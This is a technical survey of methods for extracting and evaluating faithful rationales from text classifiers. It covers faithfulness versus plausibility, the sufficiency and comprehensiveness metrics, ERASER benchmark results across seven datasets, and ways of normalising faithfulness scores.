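# Extracting faithful rationales from text classifiers, from single sentences to long documents

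## What an extracted rationale is and what it means for it to be faithful

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or the site of a tumour for a pathology report. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and people cannot tell why a text received its label by reading the network's millions of learned numbers. A rationale is the part of the input, from a few words to several sentences, that a person or a method offers as the reason for the classifier's decision. An extracted rationale consists of words copied from the input, unlike a free-text explanation, which a person or a language model composes.

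*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the example review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". A classifier splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each label, such as 0.95 for positive and 0.05 for negative. One candidate rationale for the positive label is "gorgeous" and "seductive"; another is "a" and "movie".

Nearly every reader would pick the adjectives. But suppose that favourable reviews in the training data tended to contain "movie" and unfavourable ones "film". A classifier could label most reviews correctly by learning this pattern, and it would also label "a dull, clumsy, endless movie" positive. For that classifier, "a" and "movie" explain the decision better than the adjectives, which had little to do with it.

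An odd-looking rationale can also be wrong. Basu and Chakraborty examined four cases in which a scoring method ranked "a" above words like "gorgeous". In all four, every random set of tokens of the same size preserved the model's prediction at least as well as the rationale did. Readers have to test the model to find out whether an odd-looking rationale is wrong, because they can't tell from the words alone.

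### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reflects what the model relied on for a given prediction. Plausibility is how well the rationale agrees with the reasons people would give, whether or not the model used them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many researchers conflated the two. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation as the model's actual reasons. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case; an implausible one might at least make the judge suspicious.

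They also argued that people cannot test faithfulness by rating rationales. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the rationale, so the ratings measure plausibility. Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the labels that come with highlighted content words, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier reached its label.

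Measurements on real models fit this argument. Basu and Chakraborty ran three language models on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators marked the words that decide whether one sentence follows from the other. For each pair, they measured how much the highest-ranked tokens overlapped with the annotators' words and how often those tokens preserved the prediction better than random ones. The correlation between the two was smaller than 0.04 for every model. A weak link remains possible, because the test covered only one dataset and, with about 400 examples per model, could easily have missed a correlation below 0.14.

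Developers need faithful rationales to find spurious cues, which are features that correlate with a label in the data but have no bearing on its meaning. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. Their explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A rationale full of religious vocabulary would have looked plausible but hidden the classifier's reliance on these unrelated words.

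Clinicians have to know whether a suggested diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of language models for clinical decision support, reports that only 19.2% of the symptoms the models cited had driven the answer. Auditors may have a legal reason to check what drove a decision. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point to United States credit law, which requires a lender that refuses a loan to send the applicant its principal reasons. Those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. Anyone checking whether a model exploits a sensitive feature such as gender also needs to know the actual basis of its decisions.

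Jacovi and Goldberg observed that researchers mostly treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and refuted one method after another by counterexample. They thought this unproductive because every method fails by that standard. An explanation approximates what the model did and so loses information, which means it must differ from the model on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed grading faithfulness instead, either by model and task (a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering) or by region of the input space, down to a single text. They left open how to calculate such a grade.

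### Two routes to a rationale

One way to extract a rationale starts with a trained classifier. A token-scoring method scores each input token by its importance to the predicted label, and the rationale is either the k highest-scoring tokens or the run of k consecutive tokens with the highest total score. Attention scores are weights that the network computes as it combines information from different tokens. Gradient scores measure how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in a token's numerical representation. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes random words from many copies of the text and fits a weighted sum of words to the classifier's outputs. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) note in *UNIREX* that scoring does not reduce the classifier's accuracy, because it happens after training. But the classifier has read the whole text, and the scores are only a hypothesis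 about which parts mattered. Attention is a doubtful guide because, by the time the network weights a word, the word's representation may already contain information from any other word in the text, as Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*.

The alternative is to build the selection into the model. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) jointly trained a selector that picks part of the text and a predictor that assigns the label from that part alone. They wanted the selected words to be few, to form coherent phrases, and to yield nearly the same prediction as the full text. In their example, a beer gets five stars for its look, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Jain and colleagues call such a model faithful by construction, since the predictor receives no other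 words. However, these select-then-predict models are hard to train and usually less accurate than a classifier that uses the full text.

The guarantee also covers less than it seems to, because the selector has read the whole text. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an invented example in which a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to go with negative reviews, but it has also learned to imitate human rationales, which avoid citing "Iran". It therefore passes on only the word "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" flips the label, so the rationale doesn't show why the review was labelled negative, even though it was all the predictor saw.

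### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To check whether a classifier relied on a given rationale, one can edit the text and watch the predicted probability. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, defined two scores for this purpose. Both start from p(full), the probability that the model gives to its predicted label when it reads the full text, and both follow that same label through the edits:

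sufficiency = p(full) − p(rationale only)

comprehensiveness = p(full) − p(rationale removed)

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it is given only the rationale, and comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed. A low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score are good. These definitions are still in use in 2026, for example in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) and, for hate speech, in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026).

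Suppose the rationale for the film review is "gorgeous" and "seductive", and p(full) is 0.95. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 on those two words alone and 0.60 on the remaining text, "a witty movie". Sufficiency is then 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The two adjectives alone recover most of the original probability, and removing them lowers it substantially. But at 0.60 the prediction is still positive, so something in the remaining text, perhaps "witty", also supports that prediction. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, which happens when removing the rationale raises the probability of the predicted class.

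The best result is a low sufficiency score with a high comprehensiveness score, which means that the rationale is enough by itself and the rest of the text cannot replace it. Other combinations are harder to interpret. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives examples from scoring rationales that people had marked. The paper reverses sufficiency so that higher is better, but the cases below are converted back to the raw form, where lower is better.

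When both scores are low, the rationale is enough but the model can do without it. One cause is redundant evidence. In a Wikipedia comment containing two insults, the annotator marked only one. That insult was enough for the label "personal attack", but deleting it moved the probability by only 0.001 because the other insult remained. A more serious cause is a model that favours one label by default. For the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one", the rationale was empty because there was no attack to mark. The classifier predicted "no attack" from an empty text almost as confidently as from the full one, so the empty rationale had a nearly perfect sufficiency score of about 0.03. Normalised versions of the scores correct for this default.

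When both scores are high, the model's prediction depends on the rationale, but the rationale alone isn't enough to produce it. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying" on it in the second, and the annotator marked those two verbs as the contradiction. Removing them lowered the model's probability by 0.999, and keeping only them lowered it by 0.998. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to learn that the two verbs conflict.

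A high sufficiency score with low comprehensiveness means that the rationale is neither enough for the prediction nor needed for it. This suggests that the model relied on something else, though missing context can produce much the same pattern. For example, the marked evidence for a claim about an album's release year omitted the album's title. Sufficiency was 0.995, about as bad as it can be, and comprehensiveness was only 0.224.

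The scores are only indirect evidence of what the model relied on. An edited text such as "gorgeous seductive" is unlike anything in the training data, which may account for some of the lost confidence. The two scores can also rank two rationales differently, as Shanklin and colleagues prove. If one rationale scores 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.10 for comprehensiveness, and another scores 0.30 and 0.50, the first is better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. The choice between them depends on whether the explanation should show enough evidence to support the prediction or the evidence the model could not do without.

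### Granularity and the rationale ratio

As Carton and colleagues point out, a rationale can also do well on both scores while being full of irrelevant words. In the extreme case, the rationale is the entire text. Its sufficiency is exactly zero and removing it leaves the model with no input, but it explains nothing. The scores are therefore meaningful only alongside a limit on length, usually a rationale ratio, which is the share of the input's tokens that the rationale may contain. Researchers must also choose a granularity, the size of the unit that the method selects: single tokens, contiguous spans, sentences or paragraphs.

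Both choices depend on how long the input is. In DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, the e-SNLI texts average 16 tokens and the human rationales cover 27.3% of them, or about four tokens. The Evidence Inference texts are full articles on clinical trials and average 4,761 tokens. The task is to say whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change some outcome, and the rationales cover 1.34% of the text, or about 64 tokens. Neither ratio would be useful for the other dataset. At 27.3%, an Evidence Inference rationale would be about 1,300 tokens, which is long for an explanation, and at 1.34%, an e-SNLI rationale would be about a fifth of a token.

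Granularity changes with input length for a related reason. If the input is one sentence, a method that selects sentences can only return the whole input, so it has to select words or short phrases instead. In a 4,000-word article, 60 single words from 60 different places might restore the model's prediction, but a reader could hardly check them. The word "increase" means little without the outcome that increased and any "no" before it. A sentence keeps these together, though it may also include words the model ignored. Human annotations follow the same pattern, with a single piece of marked evidence averaging 1.8 tokens in e-SNLI and 39.3 in Evidence Inference. Clinical text falls between them. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses cancer pathology reports averaging 578 words, in which specialists'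 highlights averaged 13.6 words, about 4% of the report.

However, human rationales are an uncertain guide to the right ratio, because their length depends on whether annotators mark just enough evidence or all of it. In the benchmark's validation data for film reviews, the original rationales cover 7.45% of the text, compared with 19.1% on the reviews where annotators marked everything relevant. For Evidence Inference, coverage rises from 1.38% to 4.47%.

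Researchers commonly fix one ratio per dataset. Jain and colleagues used 20% for single-sentence reviews, 10% for abstracts of clinical trials and 30% for full-length film reviews. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, object that texts within a dataset also differ, so one ratio makes some rationales too short and others too long. Their procedure tries every length up to a maximum, masks that many of the top-scoring tokens, and keeps the length at which the model's output changes most. Choosing the length, scoring method and rationale type separately for each text in this way gave more comprehensive rationales than fixed settings did. Part of that gain follows from the method itself, since the procedure searches for the largest change on removal and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing.

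## A benchmark comparison across seven tasks, from 16 to 4,761 tokens

Before 2020, researchers tested methods for extracting rationales on different datasets and with different scores, so their results were hard to compare. ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) was an attempt at a common test. DeYoung and colleagues put seven existing datasets into one format, hired people to mark more evidence where the original marks were incomplete, and ran several simple models as baselines. Those models are far weaker than current ones, but their results still matter here because they cover a 300-fold range of text lengths and include accurate classifiers with poor rationales.

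### The seven datasets

All seven are classification tasks, and each text comes with a label and the evidence people marked for it. The share of the text that people marked refers to the training data. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between annotators, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Unit marked | Share marked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
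| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 16 | words | 27.3% | 0.743 |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 28 | short snippets | 26.6% | 0.619 |
| MultiRC | Is this candidate answer to a question about a passage correct? | 303 | sentences | 17.4% | 0.728 |
| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 327 | sentences | 20.0% | 0.854 |
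| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | short snippets | 9.35% | 0.712 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | long passages | 6.64% | 0.618 |
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not significantly change an outcome? | 4,761 | snippets | 1.34% | not measured |

*A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) classifies four of these datasets as "snippet". But a piece of evidence in that class averages 7.4 tokens in CoS-E and 110 in BoolQ, where people marked the passage that answers the question.

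DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement in two ways, so the figures are not directly comparable. For e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and BoolQ, they compared each annotator with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own vote and so raises the figure. For CoS-E, MultiRC and FEVER, members of the team marked a sample and compared it with the existing rationales. The FEVER figure, the highest, is based on 24 documents.

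The evidence is thinnest for the longest texts. The BoolQ annotators worked on articles of 800 to 1,500 tokens, less than half the dataset's average. For Evidence Inference, medical professionals marked 125 articles, each taking about 31 minutes and costing about $13, but only one person read each article. The team expected experts to agree but did not check. We therefore don't know what score a second expert would get on these articles, which would be the natural upper limit for a model.

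### Scores for agreement with people

ERASER has three scores for how well a rationale matches the human one. Token F1 counts individual tokens. Precision is the share of the selected tokens that people had also marked, and recall is the share of the marked tokens that the model selected. F1 combines them:

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Intersection-over-union F1, or IOU F1, counts whole spans. The IOU of two spans is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of tokens in either. A predicted span counts as a match if its IOU with some human span is above 0.5, and F1 is calculated from the number of matches.

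Suppose people marked a span of 10 tokens and a model selects a 10-token span that shares seven of them. Together the two spans cover 13 tokens, so the IOU is 7/13 = 0.54 and the model gets full credit. If they share only six tokens, the IOU is 6/14 = 0.43 and the model gets no credit, although its token F1 only falls from 0.7 to 0.6. A model that selects every other word of the human span has a token F1 of 0.67, but its IOU F1 is zero because each word counts as a separate span with an IOU of 0.1.

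Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with rationales made of single words. Most overlaps in their tests were below 0.5, and one sentiment classifier had a token F1 of 23.3% and an IOU F1 of 3.1%. They judged IOU F1 too coarse for these rationales.

The third score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), is for methods that score every token without selecting any. The evaluator lowers a cut-off from the highest token score to the lowest and plots precision against recall at each step. If every marked token scores higher than every unmarked one, the area is 1.

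All three scores measure plausibility, and they depend on how completely people marked the evidence. Clinical-trial articles tend to repeat their main findings, and the original annotators of Evidence Inference did not try to mark every repetition. A model therefore loses points when it selects an unmarked statement of the right finding. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gave the right label for 72% of a sample of these articles after the marked evidence was deleted, compared with 81% when the articles were complete. Some of those labels may be lucky guesses, but the remaining text probably still contained usable evidence.

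### One faithfulness score at different lengths

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness require a definite rationale, whereas a token-scoring method produces only a ranking. One solution is to take as many top tokens as human rationales have on average in that dataset. DeYoung and colleagues also defined a score that does not depend on a single cut-off, and they used it for their published results. They call it the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For comprehensiveness, the evaluator removes the top 1% of tokens and records the fall in the model's confidence, does the same for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and averages:

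AOPC comprehensiveness = (1/6) × Σ [p(full) − p(top b% removed)], for b = 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50

The sum has six terms because it includes the case where nothing is removed, which contributes zero. If the five removals lower the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, the score is 1.27/6 = 0.21. Even if every removal took the probability from 1 to 0, the score would be only 0.83. AOPC sufficiency is calculated the same way, except that the model reads only the top tokens.

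Percentages were meant to make texts of different lengths comparable. In tokens, however, the bins come out very differently:

| Bin | e-SNLI (16 tokens) | Movie Reviews (774) | Evidence Inference (4,761) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 8 | 48 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 39 | 238 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 77 | 476 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 155 | 952 |
| 50% | 8 | 387 | 2,381 |
| Average human rationale | 4.4 | 72 | 64 |

For an average e-SNLI pair, the two smallest bins contain less than one token, so a program must either round up to a whole word or remove nothing. Four of the five bins are smaller than the human rationale. Comprehensiveness on e-SNLI therefore mostly measures how the model's output changes when one to three words are removed. For sufficiency, the model must label a sentence pair from a few words at most, and on one or two of the five tests it may get none.

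On Evidence Inference, only the 1% bin is smaller than the human rationale. Suppose 64 tokens decide the label. A method that ranks them first will do about as well on the four larger bins as one that scatters them among the top 238, because each of those bins includes all 64 tokens in both cases. The score can show that a method found the right region of a long article, but it is a poor test of whether the method could give a reader a short rationale.

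### Why no baseline ran unchanged on all seven datasets

For the token-scoring baselines, DeYoung and colleagues used BERT, a pre-trained network whose representation of each word depends on the words around it. BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and the average film review is longer than that, so they split long texts into pieces and restarted the position numbering with each piece. A second network, an LSTM, then read BERT's output in order, and they hoped it would learn to compensate for the breaks. On BoolQ and Evidence Inference, they could not run BERT even in pieces. They used GloVe vectors instead, which represent a word by the same numbers in every context, so "increase" has the same representation whether or not "no significant" comes before it.

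The select-then-predict baselines included two versions of the model by Lei and colleagues, one trained on labels alone and one also trained on human rationales. Both versions can select any subset of the tokens. The benchmark team lacked the computing power to run them with BERT on the larger datasets, so they used GloVe for FEVER, BoolQ and Evidence Inference.

The other select-then-predict baselines were pipelines, in which one module learns from human rationales to select evidence and a separately trained module labels the text from that evidence. The simpler pipeline reads a text sentence by sentence with a small recurrent network, and the stronger one uses BERT in both modules. Because the selector processes one sentence at a time, the BERT pipeline could run on the long articles in Evidence Inference. But these pipelines can select only whole sentences, which is no use when the input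 is a question or a pair of short sentences, so for CoS-E and e-SNLI the team left out the simpler pipeline and retrained the BERT one to select tokens.

So a method that appears to have results on all seven datasets was really two or more models. DeYoung and colleagues concluded that the field needed models that could adapt to both the length of the input and the right size of rationale.

### Accurate labels with poor rationales

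The team reported agreement with people but no faithfulness scores for the select-then-predict baselines, because it regarded these models as faithful by construction. Each cell gives the label score, IOU F1 and token F1, in that order. The label score is accuracy for CoS-E and macro F1, the average of each label's F1 score, for the other tasks.

| Dataset | Lei and colleagues' model, labels only | Same model, with human rationales | BERT pipeline |
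|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.903 / 0.261 / 0.379 | 0.917 / 0.693 / 0.692 | 0.733 / 0.704 / 0.701 |
| CoS-E | 0.476 / 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.477 / 0.255 / 0.331 | 0.344 / 0.389 / 0.519 |
| MultiRC | 0.648 / 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.655 / 0.271 / 0.456 | 0.633 / 0.416 / 0.412 |
| FEVER | 0.718 / 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.719 / 0.218 / 0.234 | 0.877 / 0.835 / 0.812 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.920 / 0.012 / 0.322 | 0.914 / 0.124 / 0.285 | 0.860 / 0.075 / 0.145 |
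| BoolQ | 0.380 / 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.381 / 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.544 / 0.052 / 0.134 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 / 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.461 / 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.708 / 0.455 / 0.468 |

On Movie Reviews, the labels-only model had the best label score, 0.920, and the worst IOU F1, 0.012, but also the best token F1, 0.322. It selected words that people had marked, though far from all of them, and probably in fragments that rarely covered half of a human span. IOU F1 therefore exaggerates the mismatch between the model's selections and the human ones.

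e-SNLI is better evidence that a good label score guarantees little about the rationale. Learning from human rationales raised the model's token F1 from 0.379 to 0.692 but its label score only from 0.903 to 0.917. The architecture and the texts were the same, so two quite different selections of words led to nearly the same labels.

On MultiRC and CoS-E, training failed for the labels-only model, and its selections had no overlap with the human evidence. Its label scores were barely lower, at 0.648 against 0.655 on MultiRC and 0.476 against 0.477 on CoS-E, where guessing among five answers would give 0.2. The model's input includes the question and the candidate answer, so it may have predicted from those without using the passage.

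The zeros on BoolQ need a different interpretation because the models also predicted the labels poorly. Their macro F1 scores were 0.380 and 0.381, while always choosing the more common of the two answers would score between 0.33 and 0.5. The models had probably not learned the task, so their rationales don't help explain why accurate models produce poor rationales.

To test faithfulness with the token-scoring baselines, the team trained one classifier per dataset and ranked its tokens by attention, by gradients, by LIME and at random, averaging the random results over ten runs. Each cell gives AOPC comprehensiveness (higher is better), then AOPC sufficiency (lower is better).

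| Dataset | Label score | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
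| Movie Reviews | 0.970 | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |

The e-SNLI classifier had a label score of 0.960, yet the tokens it attended to most preserved its predictions less well than random tokens did (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). LIME found much better rationales for the same predictions, so the classifier can't be the only reason for the poor result. On Movie Reviews, where the classifier was also accurate, with a label score of 0.970, attention did much better than random selection (0.097 against 0.330). Whether a classifier appears to have a good explanation therefore depends on the method used to score tokens and the task, as well as on the classifier.

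LIME scored best on both measures for every dataset except Evidence Inference. This is partly to be expected, because LIME works much as the test does, by deleting words and measuring how the output changes.

In a summary for Salesforce, where three of the team worked, DeYoung and colleagues wrote that many models came near human performance on these datasets but lagged far behind in explaining their predictions. That description fits Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, where label scores were high, but not CoS-E, BoolQ or Evidence Inference, where the classifiers scored below 0.5 on the labels.

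### Attention and agreement with people

By AUPRC, attention agreed best with the human rationales on five of the seven datasets. These include the two longest, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, where attention scored 0.506 and 0.525 and no other method scored above 0.074. LIME did better on faithfulness, however, which DeYoung and colleagues took as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

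Those two figures may be artefacts of the calculation. If attention gives nearly all of an article's 4,761 tokens the same score, the precision-recall curve has only two points. By convention, it starts at a precision of 1 when recall is 0, and it ends at a precision of about 0.014, the share of marked tokens, when recall is 1. The area under a straight line between those points is 0.507, almost exactly the reported figure. The same calculation for BoolQ gives about 0.537, also close to the reported figure. On Evidence Inference, attention's faithfulness scores were practically the same as random ones, as they would be if attention hardly distinguished between tokens.

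Among the other five datasets, attention led on Movie Reviews, MultiRC and CoS-E, and LIME led on FEVER and e-SNLI. The contrast between attention as the plausible method and LIME as the faithful one is weaker than the full set of results suggests.

### Why raw scores do not compare across tasks

Random rankings scored an AUPRC of 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.594 on CoS-E. An AUPRC of 0.5 would therefore be about 36 times chance on Evidence Inference but below chance on CoS-E.

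In a long text, a random ranking scores close to the share of tokens that people marked. In a short text, it scores higher on average because a marked token often lands near the top by luck. If four of 16 tokens are marked, the average is about 0.37 rather than 0.25, which is close to the 0.357 that the team measured on e-SNLI. The same reasoning gives only about 0.34 for a text like those in CoS-E, so the measured 0.594 must have some further cause, perhaps that the scoring covered the question but not the five answers.

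Faithfulness scores have the same problem. LIME's sufficiency scores differed widely, at 0.389 on e-SNLI and 0.014 on FEVER, but its improvement over chance was similar on both. Random tokens scored 0.487 and 0.122, so LIME improved on them by 0.098 on e-SNLI and 0.108 on FEVER. Subtracting the random score helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because a FEVER classifier that loses only 0.122 of its confidence on random tokens leaves little room for any method to do better.

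### Length, task, model and annotation change together

The tables cannot show whether rationales get worse as texts get longer, because more than length changes between tasks. From e-SNLI to Evidence Inference, the length grows 300-fold, but the task also changes from comparing two sentences to reading clinical trials, the classifier from BERT to GloVe, and the marked evidence from single words to passages of about 39 tokens.

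Scores can differ widely between tasks with texts of similar length. MultiRC texts average 303 tokens and FEVER texts average 327, and people marked whole sentences as rationales in both, but the BERT pipeline had an IOU F1 of 0.416 on MultiRC and 0.835 on FEVER.

This pipeline's results are explained better by how closely the selected unit matches the human evidence in length than by the length of the whole text. Pieces of human evidence average 31 tokens on FEVER, 22 on MultiRC and 39 on Evidence Inference, close to the average sentence lengths of 27, 20 and 31. These are the three longer-text datasets on which the pipeline's IOU F1 was above 0.4. BoolQ evidence averages 110 tokens and BoolQ sentences 20, so one average sentence covers less than a fifth of the evidence and cannot count as a match. In Movie Reviews, sentences are longer than the evidence. They average 21 tokens, while the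 marked spans average about 8 in the training data and 13 in the exhaustively marked reviews. The pipeline scored 0.052 on BoolQ and 0.075 on Movie Reviews, far below its 0.455 on Evidence Inference, which has the longest texts.

To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to vary only the amount of text while keeping the task, the model and the annotation fixed. BERT's limits made that difficult in 2020, before architectures for long documents became common.

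Later work with stronger models has not fully separated these factors either. Elbakian and Carton asked language models to quote their evidence and counted how often a response contained no valid quotation. GPT-4's rate was 2% on MultiRC and 40% on Evidence Inference, but they used a weaker GPT-4 variant for the long articles. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro for both datasets, and its rates were 2% and 25%. Because the model is the same, this comparison is stronger evidence that length matters, although the task and the annotation still differ.

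### Whether a later benchmark has replaced ERASER

The baselines are obsolete as classifiers. The best of them scored 0.708 on Evidence Inference. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the language model gpt-6-luna full trial articles and asked whether the treatment had made a significant difference, which is a two-way version of the task. The model answered correctly about 90% of the time.

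ERASER's datasets have lasted better. Yao and colleagues used the evidence marked in MultiRC, FEVER and Evidence Inference to test methods of shortening a text without losing what later questions will need. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to change their own predictions by editing film reviews and e-SNLI pairs. They used ERASER's human rationales to check whether the models had edited the words that people had marked.

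Several newer benchmarks overlap with ERASER, but none combines its range of text lengths with human rationales and faithfulness scores for classification. Wang and colleagues' 2022 benchmark has carefully marked rationale words for three tasks in English and Chinese. It tests faithfulness mainly by checking whether a method ranks the tokens in a similar order after the text is slightly reworded. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) tests whether highlights correctly show which supplied text a language model used in question answering. All the methods it examined had trouble with long contexts.

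ICEBench, which Basu and Chakraborty released in 2026, is the closest to a successor to ERASER for measuring faithfulness. It covers seven language models, four English tasks and six other languages, but only two scoring methods. Like ERASER, it compares every rationale with random ones, and the rationales did worse than random in a third of the configurations. It also varies how the tester removes words from the text, which alone changed the faithfulness score by up to 44 percentage points.

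## Tests of the faithfulness metrics themselves

On some tasks, random tokens have scored as well as the tokens that a method ranked highest. The problem may lie in the method or in the metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Researchers can't directly observe what a network relied on, so they have no ground truth for checking the metrics. Instead, they have looked for cases where a score must be wrong, such as a perfect explanation with a low score or a random one with a high score.

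### Normalising against an empty input

To correct for a model's bias towards a default label, Carton and colleagues use its output on an empty input. Their reversed form of sufficiency, in which a high score is good, is:

S(rationale) = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale only))

S(empty) is the same quantity for an empty rationale. The normalised scores are:

normalised sufficiency = [S(rationale) − S(empty)] / [1 − S(empty)]

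normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(rationale removed)) / [1 − S(empty)]

The divisor, p(full) − p(empty), is the model's gain in confidence when it is given the full text instead of an empty input. Normalised sufficiency is the share of this gain that the rationale provides by itself, and normalised comprehensiveness is the share lost when the rationale is removed. Carton and colleagues clip both scores to between 0 and 1.

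In the film review example, the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the full text, 0.80 for the rationale alone, and 0.60 for the text without the rationale. Suppose it gives 0.50 for an empty text. The divisor is then 0.45. S(rationale) is 0.85 and S(empty) is 0.55, so normalised sufficiency is 0.30/0.45 = 0.67. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.35/0.45 = 0.78.

If the empty text instead gets 0.90, the divisor shrinks to 0.05, normalised sufficiency becomes −0.10/0.05 = −2, and normalised comprehensiveness becomes 0.35/0.05 = 7. After clipping, the same rationale has the worst possible sufficiency and the best possible comprehensiveness. Small changes in probability also affect the scores much more. If the rationale alone gave 0.94 instead of 0.91, its normalised sufficiency would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, whereas with an empty-text probability of 0.50 it would rise by only 0.07.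 If the empty text gets the same probability as the full text, the formula divides by zero. In a two-label task, these problems affect mainly the default label, because a model that gives "positive" 0.90 for an empty text gives "negative" only 0.10.

The correction did remove some misleading results. The short or empty human rationales for harmless Wikipedia comments no longer looked sufficient. In FEVER, normalising evened out the difference in comprehensiveness between claims that the text supported and claims that it refuted. Similar differences remained in Movie Reviews and MultiRC, so the default label was not their cause.

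### Limits that differ between models

Normalising against an empty input does not make scores comparable between models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC*, using models simple enough that each feature's true importance is known. They calculate AOPC by erasing one feature at a time until none is left and averaging the drops in output.

Comprehensiveness can give perfect explanations of two models different scores. For example, models A and B might each add up four features, worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in A and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in B. Removing the features one at a time, from most to least important, lowers A's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.75. For B, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. B's explanation scores higher because B relies on fewer features. Carton and colleagues' correction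 would not change this difference, since the gap between the outputs on full and empty input is 1 for both models.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the features could achieve for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The possible range is 0.50 to 0.75 for A and 0.35 to 0.90 for B. Rescaled to these ranges, a raw comprehensiveness of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for A and 0.64 for B. Finding the exact limits means trying every ordering of the words, and 12 words have about 479 million orderings. For longer texts, a beam search estimates the limits by keeping only the most promising orderings at each step.

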